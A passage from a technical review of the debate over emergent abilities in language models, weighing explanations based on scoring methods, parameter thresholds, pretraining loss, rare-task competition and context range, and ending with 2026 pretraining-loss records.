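- They also created apparent jumps in image models. A network's average error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly with size, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

They concluded that some reported abilities are products of the scoring. They did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

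As with multi-step tasks, exact-match scoring creates a sharp rise only if the loss on the answer tokens falls much faster than the loss on general text. If the answer loss fell only at the rate in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the score for full answers would stay below 1% throughout the table. The scoring method doesn't explain why some tasks improve so much faster.

### Why the objection matters for a continuous measure

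If the jump in a reported ability disappears under a continuous measure, a parameter threshold is not needed to explain it. But smooth improvement below the threshold would not by itself refute the theory, since the error in the linear simulation also fell steeply before the threshold. Similarly, in Wei and colleagues' analysis of LaMDA, cross-entropy on six tasks improved before the scores did. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the scores rose. The linear explanation specifically requires the small models' errors to grow with sequence length, and these curves do not separate the results by length.

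On the three multiple-choice tasks, cross-entropy may have improved for reasons largely unrelated to choosing the right answer. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as the models grew, and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues attribute the joint movement to larger models giving less extreme probabilities.

The Brier score has the same weakness. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to one of two options, chosen at random. Its average Brier score is $(0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41$. A model with no more information about the answer that assigns 50% to each option scores 0.25, which is better because lower scores are better. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA could therefore partly reflect falling overconfidence. The gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers would be a better continuous measure for these tasks,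 and that gap opened at a particular model size.

### Criticisms of the scoring objection

Berti and colleagues criticize the GPT-3 experiment for several reasons. Counting wrong tokens can be misleading in arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object to a plot with a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise in accuracy from 10% to nearly 100% look like modest progress. No statistical test was done of how well the smooth curves fit, which they also criticize. Another limitation is that the experiment used only four models, and none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters was available to show whether the improvement was gradual.

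The BIG-Bench analysis measured abruptness by dividing the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. Berti and colleagues consider its cutoff of 100 too strict and suggest that values of 20 or more might also count. Their example is four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which most people would call a jump. But that example has a value of only 8.5, so even the lower cutoff would exclude it, because the measure works poorly with so few models.

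Their other counterexamples are tasks, such as French–English translation, that showed jumps even when partly correct answers earned credit. Wei and colleagues made the same point about three BIG-Bench tasks. However, partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. BLEU, a standard measure for translation, counts matching sequences of up to four words and can be zero when no four-word sequence matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the error per token produced sharp changes in BLEU.

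Stronger evidence comes from loss measurements. Berti and colleagues cite experiments by Gu and others (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Models' learning of the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, even when the researchers measured validation loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Some jumps in continuous measures occur during training rather than across model sizes. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous shifts in word length, vocabulary and other properties of a model's output.

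### The same network trained hundreds of times

Most scaling curves use one training run per size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks trained on sums with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit sums. They wrote the digits from last to first, with markers for each position.

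At many network sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As networks got larger, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose more gradually.

A curve based on one run per size can therefore show a jump at a size where nothing special happens. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. If we train one network of each size, there is a 42% chance that the smaller fails and the larger succeeds, and a 12% chance of the reverse. In a second task, counting from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave a nearly linear improvement with size and others a sharp jump, with the same data and training settings.

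To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, they took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over the test. This measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities, yet the runs still formed two clusters, so continuous measures don't always turn jumps into smooth curves. The result also means that the size at which one run succeeds depends partly on chance.

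Highly successful runs on the addition task still required a minimum size. They appeared suddenly when a six-layer network reached a width of two attention heads (parallel units within a layer), or when a network with eight heads per layer reached three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. The linear theorem corresponds more closely to the minimum size than to these larger sizes, because it concerns the best predictor in a family, not the one that training usually finds.

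The minimum was not a fixed number of parameters, though. The six-layer network that succeeded has about 1.2 million parameters apart from its token table, while the two-layer network that fell short has about 6.3 million, by the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width². On the counting task, single-layer networks were nearly perfect at the training length but failed at every width on sequences twice as long. An error that appears only on longer sequences resembles the linear prediction, but widening the single layer did not remove it. Adding layers did, as we would expect from Wei and colleagues' suggestion, although a few layers were enough for answers with dozens of steps because the networks wrote each step down.

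Zhao and colleagues also tested larger language models, but training them from scratch many times would have taken too much compute. Instead, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while all versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were in the better group. The groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss. With more than 20% MMLU data, every version of the smaller model also succeeded, so more examples of the task could make up for having fewer parameters.

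The failing group scored near 0% because it did not answer with one of the four letters, and the better group began at 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The experiment therefore shows an abrupt difference in learning the answer format more than in learning to answer exam questions.

### Why larger models learn rare tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different reason why size matters. A network trained on many tasks has limited room for features, and training fills that room with the ones that reduce average loss the most. Rare tasks contribute little to the average, so a small network may never learn them, however long it trains.

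They prove this for a network that can keep $N$ features while learning a mixture of linear regression tasks. A feature's value to the network is

$$u = \pi \lambda$$

where $\pi$ is how often its task appears and $\lambda$ is how much of that task's error the feature removes. The best network keeps the $N$ features with the highest values of $u$.

If a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task makes up 5%, and the features of each remove errors of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, each feature's value is the error it removes multiplied by its task's frequency. The common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all higher than the 0.05 of the rare task's first feature. A network with room for four features therefore uses them all for the common task. A fifth feature goes to the rare task and removes 61% of that task's error, but only 3% of the original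 average error.

Performance on the rare task improves abruptly with model size on a continuous measure, while the average loss falls in small steps. This effect doesn't require long sequences or persistent modes, and the threshold size depends on the rest of the training data. If the rare task made up 15% of the examples, its first feature would be the third one the network kept.

Training adds a second difficulty. Before a small network sees more examples of a rare task, updates for common tasks overwrite what it learned from the earlier ones. A larger network retains more of what it learned. Huang and colleagues tested this by keeping the total number of rare examples fixed and presenting them in larger batches, further apart. The longer gaps hurt small networks much more than large ones.

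They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. Each example was only three tokens long. One task was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens and compare two of them. The other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The frequency of the examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare versions, and they also succeeded on pairs that were not in the training data, so they had learned more than a list of answers.

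With only two input tokens and a label, these tasks do not let errors build up over a long sequence. They still needed larger models, so a size requirement alone is not evidence of persistent modes. The OLMo results are weaker evidence about abruptness because they cover only five model sizes, up to fifteenfold apart. Huang and colleagues also regard their account as complementary to explanations based on what a network can represent.

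Competition between tasks would explain several features of the 2022 list that the linear explanation does not. Fine-tuning makes a rare task common, so it should lower the model size required, as it did for eight-digit addition and following instructions. Families trained on different text should have different thresholds for the same task. A short question about an unusual subject could need a larger model than a long but familiar calculation.

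## The explanation from falling loss

Larger models usually have a lower pretraining loss, so an ability that appears at a certain model size also appears at a certain loss. If abilities depend on loss rather than size, a smaller model that reaches the same loss by training on more data should have the same abilities. Experiments on short tasks support this better than they support a fixed parameter threshold, at least for models that have had only pretraining. They did not test the case most important to Ziemann and colleagues, in which a model must use information from far back. The average loss can also fall smoothly even if every ability has its own sharp threshold.

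### From the scaling law to skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, do not try to explain why the loss falls. They take a scaling law as given and ask what it implies for abilities. Their example is the law for the Chinchilla models:

$$L(N, D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens. No model's loss can fall below the constant 1.61, and the other two terms are the excess loss.

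A small change in the total loss can be a large change in the excess. For a very large model, going from 100 billion to a trillion training tokens lowers the loss by only 8%, from 1.95 to 1.79, but nearly halves the excess. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in the excess. Their example is a sentence by Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that is split evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, on the question of who feared violence. All of that loss is excess, because readers know that "they" are the councilmen.

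To turn this into a theory, they assume that each short piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a long list, whose contents need not be known. Multiple-choice questions added to the text test whether the model has understood it. The model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the questions about texts that require that skill.

The argument depends most on Arora and Goyal's assumption that a model's average loss on the questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text. They support it with a theorem that makes it more plausible but doesn't prove it. According to the theorem, if the excess loss at some position is $\epsilon$, there is a two-option question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. That question only asks which of two lists contains the next word, which is far from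 testing comprehension. Because of the square root, halving the excess loss lowers the limit on the probability of a mistake by only 29%.

### Why combinations of skills follow soon after

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $\theta$ of texts. Its average failure rate over skills is then also $\theta$, but the failures could be concentrated on a few skills that the model lacks entirely. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to bound how concentrated the failures can be.

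The argument compares two numbers. Let there be $M$ texts with $k$ skills each, and many more texts than skills. The number of ways to choose which texts the model fails on is about $e^{M H(\theta)}$, where $H(\theta) = -\theta\ln\theta - (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)$. Now pick a fraction $\alpha$ of the skills. For any one choice of failed texts, the probability that these skills account for a share $s$ of the skills in the failed texts, with $s$ larger than $\alpha$, is about $e^{-k\theta M K}$, where

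$$K = s\ln\frac{s}{\alpha} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-\alpha}$$

If $k\theta K$ is larger than $H(\theta)$, the probability shrinks faster than the number of choices grows, and practically no arrangement of failures can be that concentrated.

For example, suppose each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 10% of texts. The average failure rate on the worst tenth of the skills is then at most 45%. If scaling lowers the failures to 5% of texts, this limit falls to about 25%. These limits are loose, but they hold however the failures came about, and they fall almost in proportion to the loss.

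The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. Suppose two randomly chosen texts are joined, and each skill from one is paired with a skill from the other. A model that fails on 5% of single texts fails on at most 10% of joined ones. The guarantee for pairs of skills in the better model is therefore at least as good as the guarantee for single skills in the worse model. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, so by this argument pairs of skills lag one tenfold step behind single skills, groups of four lag two steps and groups of eight lag three. The paper's central result is that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at the skills themselves.

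It implies that models can handle combinations they have never seen. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion groups of four, too many for a training corpus to cover, so a model that is competent on even a tenth of them must be handling some that were not in its training data. But because the derivation uses joined texts, each skill can apply to its own half of the text, so success doesn't guarantee that the model can use both on a single problem.

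Nothing in the theory produces a jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because most abilities improve gradually and look sudden only when the plot has a logarithmic axis. Their theory also explains the fastest improvements poorly. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the term that depends on model size falls 2.4-fold, while GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose as if its error per step had fallen 11-fold. An average over all text can't account for that. The theory's mistake is probably to assume that skills are drawn at random. Arithmetic skills occur together in a small share of texts, and a model can do badly on those texts without raising its average loss much.

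### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether loss or size predicts abilities. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same architecture, tokens and mixture of English and Chinese text. For the main comparison, they trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, each from scratch, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They gave every model 12 tests, six in each language.

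Scores for models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against pretraining loss. A small model that had trained for longer did as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. Published results for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters mostly followed a common curve too, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Results for the Pythia models were also consistent with a common curve.

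On eight of the tests, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually:

- the MMLU exam questions
- C-Eval, a similar collection of exam questions in Chinese
- GSM8K, maths word problems that models solve with written reasoning
- a Chinese translation of GSM8K

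Du and colleagues therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss.

To answer the objection that all-or-nothing scoring creates such thresholds, they also measured the probability that models assigned to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. This probability began to improve at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score was already improving at losses above the threshold, which may reflect better-calibrated guesses, and it improved faster below the threshold. They do not report a continuous measure for the word problems, where one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so exact-match scoring could still explain why those scores stayed flat.

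All four thresholds fall at the same loss, but the tasks are of only two kinds, each in two languages. That loss, 2.2, also depends on the text and the tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other model families.

These results support Arora and Goyal's premise that competence depends on the loss, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. They fit less well with slow emergence, because on the exam questions even a continuous measure stayed flat before it improved.

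### How a loss threshold becomes a size threshold

If developers train models of different sizes on the same amount of data, a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size. Write the scaling law for a fixed amount of data as $L = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss of an unlimited model on that data. If an ability appears when the loss falls below $\eta$, the model must have at least

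$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. This gives Du and colleagues an explanation for the earlier reports of critical sizes. More training data lowers $L_\infty$, so it also lowers $N^*$. With the Chinchilla law and an imaginary ability that appears at a loss of 2.0, the critical sizes are as follows.

| Training tokens | Critical size (parameters) |
|---|---|
| 30 billion | none; no model is large enough |
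| 100 billion | 350 billion |
| 300 billion | 16 billion |
| 1 trillion | 4.6 billion |
| 3 trillion | 2.5 billion |
| unlimited | 0.75 billion |

The critical size falls steeply with more data, as it did for many abilities after 2022. The last row shows that even if loss alone determines whether a model has the ability, a model below 750 million parameters never gains it, because its loss levels off above 2.0 however long it trains. So a minimum size does not by itself favour the linear explanation of Ziemann and colleagues. In their theorem the minimum depends on the number of persistent modes in the task, whereas in the explanation from falling loss it depends on the rest of the training text and on how efficiently the model learns from it.

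### How many thresholds can add up to a smooth loss

Arora and Goyal assume that the loss falls smoothly, while Ziemann and colleagues argue that it jumps on some tasks. Ziemann and colleagues still call the two explanations complementary, because theirs explains the loss itself and Arora and Goyal's starts from the loss. Both explanations can be right if the loss jumps on individual tasks and the smooth curve is an average over very many of them.

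Suppose that text is a mixture of tasks numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Task $i$ makes up a share of the text proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. A model needs a size of at least $i$ to learn it, in suitable units, and loses an extra nat on each token of any task it has not learned. Every ability then has a perfectly sharp threshold. A model of size $N$ has learned the first $N$ tasks, and its remaining excess loss is

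$$\sum_{i > N} \frac{i^{-(1+a)}}{Z} \approx \frac{N^{-a}}{aZ}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $i^{-(1+a)}$ over all tasks. The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. For $a = 0.5$, $Z$ is about 2.61.

| Model size $N$ | Excess loss (nats) | Relative fall from learning one more task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.005% |

Learning task 1,001 removes all the excess loss on that task but lowers the average by only one part in 2,000, which is too small a step to see on a scaling curve.

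This is the idea behind the quantization model, which Eric Michaud and others proposed in 2023. They suggest that networks learn separate units, called quanta, and that the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of these units do. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since proved this for several simple learning problems. Dębowski's Santa Fe process has the same mathematics, with facts in place of tasks.

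However, a smooth loss is not evidence for hidden thresholds. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that loss followed a power law even on synthetic data with no power law built in, such as random walks on graphs.

The quantization picture can also explain why models of different sizes have the same abilities at the same loss. Suppose a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a task. It then misses the rarest tasks when it has too little data, just as it does when it has too few parameters. Whichever limit applies, a given loss corresponds to the same set of learned tasks. This explanation works only because the tasks that need the largest models are also the rarest.

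The linear theorem gives no reason to expect that order. A common task with many persistent modes could need a large model, while a rare task with a single mode could need only a small one. A small model with plenty of data might then learn thousands of rare tasks but fail at the common one, and a large model with less data might learn the common task but miss the rare ones. The two models could still have the same average loss.

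### How far back a model can use its context

Unlike Arora and Goyal's theory and the tests of Du and colleagues, the analysis by Cagnetta and colleagues deals with distance. They derive a gradual increase in range from the statistics of text. They study models large enough that only the amount of training data limits them.

Two tokens that are $n$ positions apart are correlated if some pairs occur at that distance more often than chance would suggest. Cagnetta and colleagues put these differences for all pairs of tokens in a table and take its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it. Correlations weaken with distance, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. (This $\beta$ is not the exponent in Hilberg's hypothesis.) In a training set of $P$ tokens, the random error in the table is about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can learn to use tokens at distance $n$ only if the correlation stands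 out from this error, so the usable range $n^*$ is the distance at which the two are equal:

$$n^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The next step is to ask how much a longer range helps. Let $H_n$ be the unpredictability of a token once the previous $n$ tokens are known. It approaches its final value as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within its range, the excess loss is what remains at distance $n^*$, which gives

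$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Both exponents come from measurements, so there is nothing left to fit. Cagnetta and colleagues counted token pairs to get $\beta$ and estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. They did this for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last row of the table follows from $\beta$.

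| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of unpredictability, $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent of the loss, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Gain in range from ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |

The values of $\gamma$ correspond to exponents of 0.68 and 0.74 in Hilberg's hypothesis, a little above those Lufkin and colleagues measured for books and scientific documents.

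Cagnetta and colleagues tested the predictions by training GPT-2-type transformers on different amounts of text. The average loss fell at about the predicted rate, and the measured exponents overlapped with the predicted range in nearly all their fits. They also checked the assumption that models learn quickly within their range. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its final value faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires.

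Their most informative test of abruptness looked at each context length $n$ separately. With more data, the loss at every length eventually bends downwards, later for longer contexts. If $P$ is divided by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$, all these curves should coincide, and they nearly did. On a logarithmic axis, then, the improvement has the same shape at long range as at short range but comes later. The linear explanation instead predicts that, as model size increases, the transition is sharper for longer sequences.

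How the range grows with data depends on how correlations fall with distance. In a linear system whose modes all fade, correlations fall exponentially, as $|\lambda|^n$. The same comparison with random error would give a range of $\ln P/(2\ln(1/|\lambda|))$, so for an eigenvalue of 0.4, a thousand times as much data would add only about four steps. With the power law measured in TinyStories, the same increase in data multiplies the range about 50-fold. If correlations never faded, every distance would come within range at the same amount of data. Text lies between these two cases, and its range grows steadily.

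The evidence covers only short distances, because even the largest training sets gave a usable range of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent of 0.94 may not apply to paragraphs or books. Model size was never the limiting factor, so the experiments also don't show whether a smaller network would be unable to use context beyond some distance.

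### Tests that separate size from loss

On most scaling curves, loss falls as model size rises, so both explanations fit the data. They predict different results if researchers change size or loss while holding the other fixed.

| Comparison | If the loss decides | If a parameter threshold decides |
|---|---|---|
| Different sizes, equal loss | equal abilities | only models above the threshold succeed |
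| Same size, lower loss from more data | the ability can appear | a model below the threshold still fails |
| Same models, longer sequences | no particular change | errors of the models below the threshold grow |

Du and colleagues found that model size made no visible difference to performance at equal loss. They also found that the ability appeared in a model of fixed size when it was trained on more data. Models with up to 6 billion parameters stayed close to chance on the four hard tests when trained on at most 500 billion tokens, but the 6-billion-parameter model rose above chance as its training continued towards 3 trillion tokens. Daniels and colleagues found that transformers whose sizes differed fiftyfold began to recall earlier linear systems at about the same loss.

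These results count against the idea that the critical sizes on the 2022 list were parameter thresholds. They don't rule out such thresholds elsewhere, because all the models in either experiment could have been above the size their tasks require. Most of the hard tests also consist of short questions, with little need to carry information through a long text.

A better test of the linear explanation would match a small and a large model on average loss and then compare them at late positions in long documents. The average includes many tokens that depend only on the last few words. A small model with extra training could be better at these and worse at tokens that depend on something thousands of positions earlier, and the average would hide the difference. The gap between the two models should widen with position if the linear explanation is right, but there should be no consistent gap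 if average loss determines long-range prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues' method could complement this test by showing whether the usable range of a small network stops growing with more data.

There are already signs that equal loss does not always mean equal ability. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. In Huang and colleagues' work, only the larger models learned the rare tasks, which hardly affected the average loss. The clearest exceptions come from training after pretraining.

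### The 2026 pretraining-loss record

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration from a record of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code. OpenAI published the record in November 2026 in Pachocki's post, which proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterward.

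The overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 40% to 47%. This looks like a small change in loss with a very large effect on ability, the pattern both explanations are meant to account for.

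How small the change really is depends on the lowest achievable loss on this code, which nobody knows. The excess over that minimum would have fallen by a sixth if the minimum were zero, but by almost half if it were 0.6. In the second case, Arora and Goyal's argument would predict a substantial gain in combined skills. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki's post mentions four weaknesses of the measure, including this unknown minimum and the omission of progress made after pretraining.

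That omission is large. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training, which taught models to reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar loss curve for Anthropic's models. He considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

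Du and colleagues measured base models, so these cases don't contradict their findings, but the cases do limit how far anyone can apply a loss threshold to finished products. The acceleration in 2026 raises a similar doubt, because loss fell faster while two broad indices of capability did not rise faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the evaluation group METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use a long output.

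The main problem in choosing between size and loss is that the record shows loss by date but not the number of parameters. If the loss had fallen at constant size, new abilities would favour the loss explanation. But several causes probably acted together. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research and then trained larger models with computing power it had not yet used. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would at least separate scale from better methods.

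Models with downloadable weights offer a more direct test, because their sizes are often public and anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on a capability index from the loss of its base model and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so size can add at most the remaining 10%, even though the largest model is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. However, 19 models is a small sample, and an index averaged over many tests could miss a threshold on one of them.
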